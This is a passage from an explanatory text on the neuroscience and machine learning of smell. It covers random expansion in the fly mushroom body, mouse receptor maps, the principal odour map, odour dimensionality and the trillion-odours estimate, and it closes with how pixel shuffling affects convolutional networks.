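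When P is exactly 2N, the readout can produce half of all labellings. For large N, this share drops abruptly from almost all to almost none as P passes 2N. A readout can therefore sort roughly 48 random patterns using 24 receptor signals, 100 using 50 channels and 4,000 using 2,000 cells.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations of the second stage fit this limit. Each simulated Kenyon cell received input from eight random channels, and 15% of the cells responded to any one mixture. A readout from 150 cells sorted 230 randomly labelled mixtures almost perfectly, and 230 is below the limit of about 300 for 150 weights. Any 150 cells would work, because the cells were all wired at random.

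However, adding more cells brought no significant benefit beyond a certain point, and the 2,000 cells of a mushroom body are unlikely to come near 4,000 associations. The main reason is that the cells do not vary independently. Two cells with seven random inputs out of fifty share about one channel on average, so they tend to fire together. If all M cells have the same variance, their participation ratio is

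PR = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²),

where r² is the average squared correlation between two cells. With 2,000 cells and a typical correlation of only 0.1, r² is 0.01 and the ratio is about 95. The activity still extends a little way into other directions, and in a world without noise a readout could use them. But Cover's limit counts a labelling as possible even if the patterns lie extremely close to the boundary between the groups, where slight noise would push some of them across.

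The fly's anatomy lowers the number further. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note evidence that each output neuron samples only a fraction of the mushroom body. The limit also assumes the best possible weights, whereas a fly adjusts its weights with a simple local rule after a few experiences.

### How many inputs each cell should have

In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated how the participation ratio depends on the number of inputs per cell. With one input each, 2,000 cells would only copy the fifty channels many times over. With too many inputs, the cells become alike. Two cells with seven of the fifty inputs share 14% of them on average, but two cells with 25 share half. The ratio was highest at about seven inputs for the fly's Kenyon cells and about four for granule cells in the cerebellum, close to the numbers anatomists had counted. An intermediate number was also best in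 Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations, where accuracy fell when they gave each cell more or fewer than eight channels.

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues' result depends on the input connections staying fixed. When they let learning adjust those connections too, dense wiring worked better.

According to Jortner (2013), in *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, each of a locust's 50,000 Kenyon cells receives input from about half of its 800 projection neurons. Jortner argues that this makes the cells as different from one another as possible. If each connection exists with probability c, two cells differ in their connections to an average of 2Nc(1 − c) projection neurons, where N is the total number of projection neurons. This average is largest at c = ½, where it is 400 of the 800. At c = 0.05, close to the fly's density, it would be only 76.

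The conflict comes from maximising different quantities. Two locust cells that differ in 400 places also share about 200 inputs, half of each cell's total. Jortner's measure counts the differences and ignores the shared inputs, while the participation ratio falls when shared inputs make cells fire together. Neither quantity directly measures how well an animal learns.

Rajagopalan and Assisi (2020), in *Effect of circuit structure on odor representation in the insect olfactory system*, compared sparse and dense wiring in simulations. Both separated odours that differed only in which projection neurons were active. When the timing of the activity also carried information, dense wiring separated odours better, but it was more likely to treat noisy versions of one odour as different odours.

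Within one design, the exact connections seem to matter little for the expansion. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated activity in the complete wiring diagram of a fly larva and compared it with rewired versions that preserved each neuron's number of connections. The correlation between odour patterns fell from 0.831 in the projection neurons to 0.675 in the Kenyon cells. A threshold on the Kenyon cells caused this drop even with the inhibitory neurons switched off. The real wiring raised the dimension of the activity by a factor of 1.42 on average, compared with 1.37 (standard deviation 0.08) for the rewired versions.

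Therianos at first found a larger expansion in the real network than in any of the 30 rewired ones, but this came from the best of three simulation runs and disappeared when the runs were averaged. The exact wiring did affect how widely activity spread. Input that entered at only 80 points reached about a fifth of the neurons in the real network and two thirds in the rewired ones. The simulation omits spikes and most of the cells' physiology, so it shows what the wiring can do but doesn't establish what neurons do in a living larva.

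Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested an ordered expansion, in which a third of the Kenyon cells took input mainly from a third of the glomeruli. Without noise, the readout became only slightly less accurate. With noise in the receptor signals, it became substantially less accurate, because the ordered wiring concentrated the input into fewer directions and made the most active cells less reliable. This supports random wiring for a fly that has to learn arbitrary labels. But they assigned the labels at random, so the test could not show any benefit from grouping channels whose odours tend to have similar consequences, such as the food channels that share Kenyon cells in the real fly.

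### Training flies on activity that no odour produced

A mushroom body built for arbitrary associations should be able to learn a pattern that no odour produces. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) tested this in living flies in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*. They used genetic tools to put a heat-sensitive channel into a random set of projection neurons, different in each fly and usually different on the two sides of the brain. The channel opens above about 25°C and makes the neurons fire.

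The researchers kept the flies at 30°C for two minutes and gave them 24 electric shocks. Control flies experienced the heat without the shocks. Each fly then walked along a track that ran from 18 to 35°C, where it could switch the neurons on or off by moving. Among flies with the heat-sensitive channel in about 31 projection neurons per side, trained flies spent an average of 98 of the first 300 seconds above 24°C, while controls spent 145. Flies without a working channel showed no such difference, so the trained flies had not simply learned to avoid warmth.

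Warth Pérez Arias and colleagues then examined the brains of 71 flies, 26 of which they had trained. Avoidance did not correlate with the number of glomeruli involved, with whether those glomeruli normally signal attractive or repellent odours, or with how well the two sides of the brain matched. With only 26 trained flies, the study could have missed a moderate effect of any of these.

Activating sets of about 15 to 21 neurons per side produced no detectable learning, and neither did activating all the neurons that the genetic tool could reach. When flies did learn to avoid the pattern, the avoidance faded after the first five minutes. Each fly had only one artificial pattern, and the test compared that pattern with its absence. So it showed that an arbitrary pattern can acquire a meaning, but not whether a fly can tell two such patterns apart.

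### What separation costs

The more widely two odours are separated, the less a fly's learning about one carries over to the other. Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analysed this trade-off in 2013 for neurons that combine their inputs at random. They found that neurons that respond to few stimuli discriminate well between similar ones, while neurons that respond to many generalise better across noisy versions of the same stimulus. In all the realistic situations they analysed, the best fraction of stimuli for a neuron to respond to was close to 0.1.

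In the example with 2,000 cells, two odours that share 9 of their 12 channels have 41% of their active cells in common when the threshold is four active inputs. Lowering the threshold to three makes 21% of all cells respond and raises the overlap to 60%. Raising it to five leaves only about 12 active cells per odour, three of them shared.

A random expansion can make simple rules harder to learn. Suppose every odour that turns on channel P is dangerous, whatever else it contains. Without the expansion, one weight on that channel would capture the rule. After the expansion, two odours with only P in common share about half an active cell on average, so a shock during one teaches the fly almost nothing about the other. The fly could still learn the rule, because 280 of the 2,000 cells receive P and meeting enough different dangerous odours would adjust most of their weights. But it would need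 many examples, where a few would be enough with the unexpanded channels.

Brains can partly combine generalisation with flexible learning. In 2020 Silvia Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a task whose rules switched between two contexts. They trained a linear readout to identify the context in some conditions, and it also worked in conditions left out of its training. Other readouts could still learn most of the arbitrary ways of dividing the same conditions into two groups. The neurons' activity therefore had enough order for the context to generalise, but not so much that it prevented flexible learning. A purely random expansion provides the flexibility, but any order that generalises has to come from its inputs.

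An expansion can still preserve that order. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha turned the fly's circuit into a hashing algorithm, which gives each item a short tag so that a computer can find similar items by comparing tags. Quanta Magazine's *New AI Strategy Mimics How Brains Learn to Smell* reports that the algorithm sometimes found similar images two to three times as well as standard methods, or matched their accuracy with about a tenth of the computation.

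This is compatible with the trade-off. As the number of shared channels in the example falls from 11 to 3, the share of common cells falls from 73% to 4%, but the order of similarity never changes. A search for the most similar item needs only that order, but a fly deciding whether to avoid a new odour also needs enough overlap, which the expansion reduces for all but the closest neighbours.

Quanta Magazine also describes a model of the moth's smell circuit that learned to recognise handwritten digits. With fewer than 20 samples it did better than standard machine learning methods, but with more data the standard methods overtook it. One would expect this of a circuit with fixed random features, because it can start learning at once but further examples cannot improve the features.

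### When the inputs have few dimensions

Dasgupta and Tosh prove that a linear readout from a large enough expansion can approximate any function of the input as closely as desired, provided the function changes no faster than a fixed rate. Each weight can be the function's average value over the inputs that activate that cell, which a simple learning rule can estimate.

The number of cells is the difficulty. For inputs with d channels, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to

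(k/m)^(1/(d−1)),

where m is the number of cells and k the number that stay active. To halve this error with the same k, the circuit needs 2^(d−1) times as many cells. With fifty channels the factor is 2^49, or more than 500 trillion. The theorem thus says little about what 2,000 cells can do with fifty channels that vary freely. Particular functions may be much easier, but the guarantee has to cover the hardest.

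The number of cells needed can still depend on the dimension of the whole input space when the inputs that actually occur have a low intrinsic dimension. Dasgupta and Tosh show this for cells whose preferred inputs are random, when only the most active cell wins. In their example, the inputs lie on a circle inside a space with many dimensions. Only cells whose preferred input happens to lie close to the circle ever fire, and nearly all the others are tuned to inputs that never occur. In four dimensions, about 13 of 2,000 cells would be in use, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors.

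A small change to the inhibition removes the problem. Each cell gets its own threshold, set so that every cell responds to the same fraction of the inputs that occur. Cells that would never have won the competition now respond to the part of the circle closest to their preference. The error then shrinks as (k/m)^(1/d₀), where d₀ is the intrinsic dimension, so for d₀ = 2 the circuit needs only four times as many cells to halve the error. Choosing the cells' preferences from the same region as the data also works, and it removes the remaining dependence on the number of channels.

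In both cases the improvement comes from fitting the circuit's thresholds or connections to its inputs. Flies may do something similar. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared two fly brains and found evidence that the mushroom body adjusts how much excitation it receives while keeping the ratio of excitation to inhibition steady. This suggests regulation but doesn't show that each Kenyon cell has a separate threshold.

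The theorems may not apply directly to smell, because they assume that the data cover a smooth surface fairly evenly, while odours made of different ingredients lie on many separate surfaces. Dasgupta and Tosh also assume that every cell receives input from all the channels. They leave open the case where each cell receives input from only a few, as in the fly.

### Where the concepts are

The random expansion makes concepts easy to learn but contains few itself. Each Kenyon cell responds to a random combination of channels, which need not correspond to a useful category. When a fly learns that certain odours are dangerous, it stores that category in the weights between the Kenyon cells and the output neurons. With different experiences, the fly would learn a different category using the same Kenyon cells.

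The food channels are a partial exception because they share Kenyon cells more often than chance predicts. Learning about one food odour should therefore carry over to others somewhat more easily than it would in a fully random circuit. This grouping comes from how the brain develops, not from the expansion itself.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' readout shows that a learner can sort 230 odour mixtures correctly without having a concept in any stronger sense. The mixtures' labels were random, so there was no rule to find, and the readout had no basis for labelling a mixture that resembled none of the 230. A fly can do better only where odours that produce similar channel activity also have similar consequences.

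## Whether smell has a hidden map

Colours can be ordered by the wavelength of light and tones by the frequency of sound, and a small change in either produces a small change in what we see or hear. Nobody has found an equally simple scale for odours, and until recently even the receptors in the nose seemed to lie in no particular order. If smell had a hidden order, an animal or a machine could use it to guess what a new odour means from odours it already knows.

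### A place for each receptor in the mouse nose

A mouse has about 1,100 types of odour receptor, and each sensory neuron in its nose uses only one of them. In the older account, the lining of the nose had a few broad zones. A neuron's zone limited which receptors it could use, and it used one of those at random. As late as 2021, *Topographic organization in the olfactory bulb* described these neurons as "almost randomly distributed". Order seemed to begin in the olfactory bulb, the first relay in the brain, where neurons with the same receptor converge on glomeruli that have nearly the same position in every mouse.

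Two papers that appeared together in April 2026 overturned this account. In *A spatial code governs olfactory receptor choice and aligns sensory maps*, Brann, Tsukahara and colleagues (2026) found that each receptor type has its own average height in the nose. The team, from Sandeep Robert Datta's laboratory at Harvard, sequenced the RNA of individual neurons to see which receptor and other genes each one used, then located the receptors in intact tissue. According to Nautilus, the work covered about 5.5 million neurons from more than 300 mice.

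Retinoic acid, a signalling molecule made from vitamin A, links a neuron's height in the nose to the receptor it makes. The signal's strength changes gradually from top to bottom, and it influences a group of genes that make some receptors more likely than others. The receptor is still partly a matter of chance, but the range of possible receptors shifts steadily with height. Some genes in the same group also guide growing nerve fibres, which helps to match positions in the nose with those in the bulb.

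The other paper came from the Harvard laboratories of Catherine Dulac and Xiaowei Zhuang. In *Spatial organization and detection of social odors in mouse primary olfactory system*, Bintu, Isogai and colleagues (2026) imaged nearly all the receptor types in thin slices of tissue from 13 mice. Their method, MERFISH, attaches fluorescent probes to each receptor's RNA. The probes light up in only some of 14 rounds of imaging, and that pattern is the receptor's barcode. A neuron that lights up in rounds 1, 2, 7 and 12, for example, has the receptor Olfr56. Bintu and colleagues checked the method in two lines of mice whose neurons carried an independent marker for one receptor. MERFISH found about three quarters of the marked neurons, and at least 95% of the neurons it identified carried the marker.

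For every pair of receptor types, they then measured how often neurons of the two types lay within 200 micrometres of each other. When a program placed types that overlapped heavily close together, nearly all the types fell along one thin curve. A single number therefore largely specifies where a receptor type lies. In the tissue, the types form overlapping rings that widen from the centre of the nose to its edge, without sharp borders. A small group of receptors instead occupies a separate region in the middle. A weaker gradient runs from the surface of the lining to its base.

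Both gradients reappear in the bulb. Receptor types near the centre of the nose send their fibres to the top of the bulb, and those near the edge send them to the bottom. Types near the surface of the lining connect towards the front, and deeper types towards the back. The correlation between position in the nose and height in the bulb was 0.97, but averaging over many receptor types hides the scatter of individual ones. The glomeruli for a given receptor lay a median of 276 micrometres apart in different animals, about three glomerulus widths. In Harvard MCB's *Mapping the Sense of Smell, Molecule by Molecule*, Bintu concludes from this consistency that the wiring is genetically programmed and not learned.

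### Order among receptors and order among smells

Receptors can have fixed positions without those positions reflecting any order among smells, just as a spreadsheet's columns can be in the same order in every copy even if adjacent columns are unrelated. The arrangement of pixels in a photograph is useful because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The map in the nose would be useful in the same way only if neighbouring receptors responded to related odours.

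The two papers establish the order of the receptors, but whether the same order applies to smells remains open. Bradford reports in *A Smell Map Reveals Insights About Olfactory Organization* that Datta's team is still exploring whether the arrangement corresponds to odour chemistry.

Some indirect evidence suggests that receptors that are neighbours in the nose respond to similar molecules somewhat more often than chance predicts. A model in *Decoding Smell from Receptor Structure* placed receptors that respond to similar molecules close together, even though it had no information about the chemistry of odorants. Bintu and colleagues found that receptors with similar genetic sequences also tend to be neighbours in the nose. But the link between sequence and position is weak. Similarity in sequence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how much two receptor types overlap in the nose,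 and adding the distance between their genes on the chromosome raises this to less than 6%.

Bintu and colleagues also tested the map with real odours. They exposed mice for 30 minutes to other mice or to bedding from a cat, then looked for neurons that had switched on Egr1, a gene that becomes active after a neuron fires. The odour of male mice activated 106 receptor types, that of females 34 and that of pups 18. The receptors for pup odour connected mainly to a small area at the top of the bulb, and those for cat odour to a thin band around its middle. This pattern does not fit an earlier hypothesis that the top of the bulb handles repellent odours and the bottom attractive ones.

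These areas suggest that the map is somewhat related to what odours mean. However, the areas overlap, and 60% of the receptors that responded to females also responded to males. Closely related receptors can also respond to different animals. One cluster responded mainly to other mice, while a neighbouring branch of the family tree responded mainly to cats. The test used four kinds of animal odour, so it cannot show how the map represents the thousands of other odours a mouse meets, including food odours. In *Mapping odorant sensitivities reveals a sparse but structured representation*, Burton, Brown and colleagues (2022) found some chemical order in the signals that reach the mouse bulb.

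The nose's response also depends on the animal's state. Seven receptor types responded to pups in virgin females, and the same seven plus 11 more responded in mothers. Even if the map of positions is fixed, the meaning of a position can change somewhat.

### Scattered activity in the piriform cortex

Signals travel from the bulb to the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, where the spatial order disappears. An odour activates about 10% of the neurons there, and they seem to be scattered across the whole area, according to the Salk Institute's *Organization—or lack of it—in brain's piriform cortex* (2018). Shyam Srinivasan and Charles Stevens counted cells in nine mice and estimated that the piriform cortex has about half a million neurons. They used this figure and earlier counts of neurons and synapses to estimate that each neuron in the bulb connects to nearly every neuron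 in the piriform cortex. That would be far denser than the fly's wiring, where each Kenyon cell receives input from about five projection neurons.

Scattered activity can still be orderly. If lemon and lime activate many of the same scattered neurons, a readout trained to respond to one will also respond to the other, wherever those neurons lie. Datta's laboratory had looked for this kind of order six years before it mapped the nose. In *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odour space*, Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020) described each molecule in a library of odorants by features such as its weight and how readily it mixes with water. They chose pairs of similar and dissimilar molecules and imaged the activity each one produced in the brains of awake mice.

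According to the Simons Foundation's *In Olfactory System, a Balance of Randomness and Order*, theories of random wiring predict that the activity for any two odours will be less alike in the cortex than in the bulb, as it is after the fly's random expansion. Some pairs did become less alike in the cortex, but others became more alike, which random connections alone cannot produce.

This is probably because piriform neurons also connect to one another. If two odours often activate some of the same cells, the connections among the cells involved can strengthen. Either odour then tends to activate cells that at first responded only to the other. Pashkovski and colleagues tested this by blocking transmission between piriform neurons while leaving the input from the bulb intact. For the odour pairs that had become more alike, activity in the cortex then resembled activity in the bulb more closely.

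Repeated exposure to chemically unrelated odours also made the activity they produced in a mouse's piriform cortex more alike. The cortex can therefore group odours that occur together in an animal's surroundings, whether or not their molecules are related. Yet the arrangement was similar from mouse to mouse, so chemistry must account for a good deal of it. Hokto Kazama's group ran a similar experiment in flies and found no such grouping in the mushroom body. Their results were consistent with a purely random expansion.

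Some of the cortex's activity doesn't follow this pattern. *Distinct information conveyed to the olfactory bulb* compared the signals that reach the mouse bulb from the nose with those that return to it from the cortex. The signals from the nose formed clear groups of similar responses to 16 odorants. Similarities among the returning signals were unrelated to these groups (correlation −0.03). The returning fibres also responded less consistently from one trial to the next, which would weaken a match but probably not erase it. These fibres carry only part of the cortex's output, so the result doesn't contradict Pashkovski and colleagues, but it shows that a later stage of the system can lose or replace chemical order.

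### Why a small chemical change can transform a smell

People's descriptions of smells often seem to follow no chemical order. In a standard example, one form of carvone smells of spearmint, while its mirror image, with the same atoms and bonds, smells of caraway. Molecules with different structures can also smell alike. According to *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, molecules from five distinct structural classes smell musky, while their mirror-image forms do not.

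A small change to a molecule can change its smell, partly because of how receptors work. A receptor is a protein with a pocket, and a molecule activates it by fitting into the pocket and forming weak bonds with its walls. The pocket has a handedness, so a mirror-image molecule may fit as badly as a left hand in a right glove. Binding strength also depends exponentially on the energy of the weak bonds. At body temperature, losing about 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes binding ten times weaker, and a single hydrogen bond can contribute that much. Moving one atom can therefore stop a molecule from activating some receptors and let it activate others, which changes the pattern of signals the brain receives.

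Chemists call such jumps activity cliffs, and they also occur in drug design. Elsewhere, smell often changes smoothly with structure. In the receptor model above, heptanal and octanal, which differ by one carbon atom, activated similar groups of receptors, while octanal and carvone activated quite different ones. A learner that assumes similar molecules smell alike will therefore often be right but sometimes badly wrong. To do better, it needs a different measure of similarity.

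### A map learned from odour descriptions

In *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (2023), Brian Lee and colleagues tried to learn such a measure. They trained a graph neural network on about 5,000 molecules that the fragrance industry had described in words such as "fruity" and "musty". The network represents each molecule as atoms connected by bonds. It starts with a short list of numbers describing each atom, and in each round it updates every atom's list using the lists of the atoms bonded to it. After a few rounds, each list also contains information about the surrounding part of the molecule. The network then combines the lists into a single description of a few hundred numbers, which a final layer uses to predict the odour words.

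The principal odour map is the model's representation of molecules just before its final layer. Molecules whose smells people describe with the same words have to lie close together on it, even if their structures look different to a chemist. Training also pushes molecules with similar structures apart when people describe their smells differently.

Lee and colleagues then tested the network on 400 molecules that were not in the training data. A panel of 15 trained people smelled each one and rated how well 55 words described it. For 53% of the molecules, the network's predictions were closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's ratings were. This is a modest standard, because people disagree a great deal about smells and an average varies much less than one person's ratings. Still, the network made its predictions from the molecules' structures alone.

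### Smells that follow metabolism

Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, tested whether the map reflects more than how perfumers use words. They used 16 datasets from nine species, including mice, flies and mosquitoes, ranging from the responses of single receptors to the behaviour of whole animals. In nearly all of them, the map predicted the results better than standard chemical descriptions did, although the ancestors of some of these species separated up to 500 million years ago. The advantage was specific to smell, and the map did worse than the standard descriptions for receptors that detect chemicals in the gut.

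Insects and mammals evolved their odour receptors independently, so a shared map needs an explanation. Qian and colleagues proposed that they share one because they live among the same sources of odour. Plants, microbes and animals make most natural odorants through chains of chemical reactions, and an animal benefits from recognising what those reactions indicate, such as ripeness or decay. On this view, two molecules should smell alike if a living thing can easily turn one into the other.

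To test the idea, the researchers took the known metabolic reactions of 17 species and counted how many steps separate one odorant from another. Distance on the map had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps, compared with 0.80 for the best standard structural measure. The map therefore accounts for about 86% of the variation in the number of steps and the structural measure about 64%, which are the squares of the correlations. The difference was clearest where a single reaction changes a molecule's structure drastically. The molecules before and after such a reaction often share a smell and lie close together on the map, even though their structures look unrelated.

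A second test used 214 molecules found in 303 essential oils. Pairs of molecules that occur in the same oil were closer together on the map than other pairs, and this effect was about twice as large as with structural measures.

People name smells after their sources, which may bias the results. If two molecules both occur in lemons, perfumers may describe both as "citrus", and a network trained on those descriptions will place them together because they share a word. This could explain part of the result with essential oils, but it can't easily explain the success with flies and mosquitoes, whose neural responses don't depend on human vocabulary.

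### What a map of single molecules leaves out

Almost every natural smell is a mixture, and the philosopher Ann-Sophie Barwich has argued that models of this type are poorly equipped for mixtures. Barwich and Elisabeth Lloyd objected in *More than Meets the AI* (2022) that the models relate molecules directly to words and treat everything between them as a black box. In the nose, molecules compete for receptors, and one molecule can block or strengthen a receptor's response to another. The smell of a mixture therefore depends on which receptors its ingredients share, and a list of the ingredients' separate smells doesn't include that information.

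Barwich and Lloyd also wrote that none of the models had succeeded. That has been too pessimistic for single molecules since the principal odour map, but the point about mixtures has more support. For *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure* (2013), Snitz, Yablonka and colleagues asked 139 people to rate how similar pairs of mixtures smelled. The 64 mixtures had between 4 and 43 ingredients. A model that compared the ingredients one by one predicted the ratings poorly. Another model added up the chemical features of all the ingredients and treated the mixture as one object. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.49 or above, and at 0.85 after the researchers optimised it.

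That success limits Barwich's objection, since the model did not represent receptors. Adding up features is a crude way to treat a mixture and ignores blocking, yet it predicted most of the variation in similarity for these mixtures. Perhaps the effects of blocking partly cancel when a mixture has many ingredients. Predicting similarity is also easier than fully describing a smell, since a model can predict that two mixtures smell alike without predicting what either smells of.

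Newer models are designed to represent the interactions. In 2025, Gary Tom and colleagues extended the principal odour map to mixtures with a model called POMMix. It looks up each ingredient's position on the map and combines the positions with an attention mechanism, which lets the weight of each ingredient depend on the others. POMMix predicted human similarity ratings better than earlier models on several datasets. In principle, attention could learn that one ingredient suppresses another, but the model has to infer this from a limited number of ratings. *Decoding Smell from Receptor Structure* starts from the receptors, as Barwich recommends. Its results with single odorants show that receptors alone contain much of the information about chemical similarity, but the results don't show how well such a model would handle mixtures.

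### How many dimensions smells have

Humans have about 400 types of odour receptor, so the signals from the nose could vary in up to 400 independent ways. In *The Perceptual Logic of Smell* (2014), Lavi Secundo, Kobi Snitz and Noam Sobel argued that the smells people perceive vary in far fewer. Colour vision shows how this can happen. Light can vary in strength at every wavelength, but the eye has three types of cone, so three numbers fix the colour a person sees. Different combinations of wavelengths can therefore look identical.

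Different mixtures can also smell alike. Sobel's group reported in 2012 that mixtures of about 30 ingredients begin to smell alike even if they share no ingredients, provided the ingredients are equally strong and chemically diverse. The group called this common smell olfactory white. In 2020, using a measure developed from Snitz's model, the group also designed pairs of mixtures that shared no ingredients and that people could not tell apart. Olfactory white is weaker evidence than these pairs that smell has few dimensions, because the average of many varied points lies near the centre of a space with any number of dimensions.

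Other estimates come from odour descriptions. A widely used atlas by the chemist Andrew Dravnieks contains ratings of more than a hundred odorants on 146 descriptive words, so each odorant is a point in 146 dimensions. In 2011 Alexei Koulakov and colleagues found that a curved two-dimensional surface accounts for more than half of the variation in these ratings, and that curved surfaces with fewer than ten dimensions account for 88%. In 2013 Jason Castro and colleagues applied a word-grouping method to the same atlas and found about ten groups, including fruity, minty and chemical.

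These figures reflect the atlas as much as the sense of smell. People have few words for odours and may give the same ratings to two odours they can easily tell apart. A sample of about a hundred odorants also can't reveal many dimensions, for the same reason that the participation ratio is too low in small samples. The estimates are best read as the number of dimensions that people can put into words.

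The shape of the space also matters. Yuansheng Zhou, Brian Smith and Tatyana Sharpee proposed in *Hyperbolic Geometry of the Olfactory Space* (2018) that odours fit into three dimensions if the space is hyperbolic, meaning that it has much more room away from the centre than ordinary space does. On an ordinary flat surface, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr. On a hyperbolic surface, in suitable units, the circumference is

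2π sinh(r), where sinh(r) = (e^r − e^(−r)) / 2.

A circle of radius 1 has a similar circumference on a flat plane and on a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, 6.3 and 7.4 respectively. At a radius of 5, the circumferences are 31 and about 466.

Hyperbolic space suits anything that branches like a tree. If every branch splits in two, ten levels produce 1,024 tips, and it soon becomes impossible to draw them all on flat paper at equal distances from their neighbours. Metabolism branches in a similar way, as one starting substance leads to several products, each of which leads to more. Zhou and colleagues measured how often molecules occur together in samples of strawberries, tomatoes, blueberries and mouse urine, and treated molecules that often occur together as close. They then compared the pattern of distances with those from spaces of different shapes and dimensions. A three-dimensional hyperbolic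 space matched both this pattern and human descriptions of odours.

If smell fits a three-dimensional hyperbolic space, methods that assume Euclidean geometry will overestimate its dimension, much as the participation ratio gives ten dimensions for points on a single closed curve. But three hyperbolic coordinates, like the four numbers of the double pendulum, may still contain a lot of information, because the volume of hyperbolic space grows exponentially with radius and leaves room for many distinguishable points.

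### The claim of a trillion odours

Assumptions about dimension decided a well-known dispute over how many odours people can distinguish. In 2014 Caroline Bushdid and colleagues put the number at more than a trillion. They mixed 10, 20 or 30 ingredients from a stock of 128 and gave 26 volunteers sets of three vials, two of which held the same mixture. Volunteers could usually pick out the odd vial if the two mixtures shared less than about half their ingredients.

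Bushdid and colleagues calculated the trillion from the number of ways to choose 30 ingredients from 128, which is about 1.5 × 10²⁹. They treated each distinguishable odour as a ball of mixtures that differ from a central one in no more than about seven ingredients, half the smallest difference people could detect. Each ball contains roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ mixtures. Dividing the total number of mixtures by the number in each ball gives 1.7 trillion distinguishable odours.

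Markus Meister objected in 2015 that the calculation assumes smell has many dimensions, because it treats each of the 128 ingredients as a separate direction in which a smell can change. If, for example, two distinguishable steps fit along each dimension of perception, three dimensions would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 odours, and forty would give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The experiment with vials measures the size of a step but not the number of dimensions. Meister showed that the same method gives absurd results for well-understood senses.

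Richard Gerkin and Jason Castro found two further problems in the same year. Modest changes to the analysis, such as a different threshold for statistical significance, could move the estimate up or down by tens of orders of magnitude. The division also gives a maximum, although Bushdid and colleagues had presented the result as a minimum. Balls leave gaps when packed, so dividing the volume of the space by the volume of a ball gives the largest number that could fit. The true number of distinguishable odours is still unknown. The estimate of a trillion isn't evidence that smell has many dimensions, because Bushdid and colleagues assumed many dimensions when they calculated it.

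### Which of the four properties smell has

Smell has a layout after all, at least in mice. Each receptor type has neighbours, and the arrangement forms without any learning about odours. That is more structure than anyone has found in the inputs to the fly's Kenyon cells. But nobody has shown that neighbouring receptors carry related signals, as neighbouring pixels in an image do, so for now the layout is weaker than an image's. Researchers also don't know whether humans share it, since nobody has mapped human receptors in this way, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Create the First Detailed 'Smell Map' of Odor Sensors*.

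The chemistry of natural odours does not have low intrinsic dimension, because they combine too many different ingredients. Odour perception probably has far fewer dimensions than the nose has receptors, but none of the published estimates is firm, because they depend on the descriptive words, odorants and geometry that researchers chose.

Whether smell has a small sufficient summary depends on what an animal needs to predict. If it needs to predict what produced an odour, the link between the principal odour map and metabolism suggests that a few hundred numbers keep much of the relevant information. That is far fewer than a full chemical description needs, but many more than the three quantities that describe gas in a box. A proper test would check whether a molecule's full structure still improves predictions about its source once its position on the map is known. Qian and colleagues compared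 the map with structural measures but did not test whether the map makes those measures redundant.

The case for a short rule is stronger than carvone and musk suggest. No chemist can write down in a few lines which molecules smell musky, yet a network that learned from 5,000 examples can predict the smells of new molecules about as well as a trained person. This would be impossible if each molecule's smell had to be memorized separately. Estimates of the number of possible odorants run into the tens of billions, so even a network with a million parameters is small compared with the number of molecules whose smells it could predict. There is a rule, but it is too long for a person to state, and a learner needs thousands of examples to find it.

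## Learning from shuffled images and spreadsheets

With images, unlike odours, researchers can measure how much the layout helps a learner by hiding it. Suppose a programmer shuffles the pixels of every image in a collection in the same way. Each image now looks like static, but it contains the same information, and anyone who knew the shuffle could reverse it. A spreadsheet with columns for age, income and postcode also reaches the learner as lists of numbers in an arbitrary order, but it has no hidden layout, so it calls for different methods.

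### Why a shuffle hurts one network and not another

A convolutional network has the layout of images built in. Its first layer works on small windows, often 3 × 3 pixels. It multiplies the nine values in a window by nine weights and adds the results, then repeats this with the same weights at every position in the image. With weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, the total is large wherever a dark area meets a bright one to its right. Nine weights are therefore enough to find such edges anywhere. Later layers apply the same procedure to the totals from neighbouring windows, which combines edges into outlines and objects.

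A shuffle undermines each step:

1. The nine pixels in a window now come from nine scattered places in the original image, so their weighted sum no longer measures an edge.
2. The pixels in the next window come from nine other places, with different positions relative to one another. Weights that happen to suit one window don't suit the next, yet the network has to use the same ones for both.
3. Neighbouring windows no longer cover neighbouring parts of an object, so the later layers have no outlines to assemble.

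In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. If three pixels have the values 5, 2 and 9 and their weights are 1, 0 and −1, the total is 5 − 9 = −4. If the pixels are shuffled into the order 9, 5, 2, the weights −1, 1, 0 give the same total. Training starts from random weights, which are equally likely to occur in any order, so it reaches the same accuracy with or without the shuffle, apart from chance. However, this design requires many weights. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, each first-layer unit has 3,072, while a unit connected only to a 3 × 3 window has 27.

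*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) measured the difference on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

| Images | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
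| Clothing | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Photographs | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Shuffling the pixels lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on digits and 31.6 on photographs. One likely reason is that the digits are centred, so a given pixel plays much the same role in every image, while a ship or a frog can appear anywhere in a photograph.

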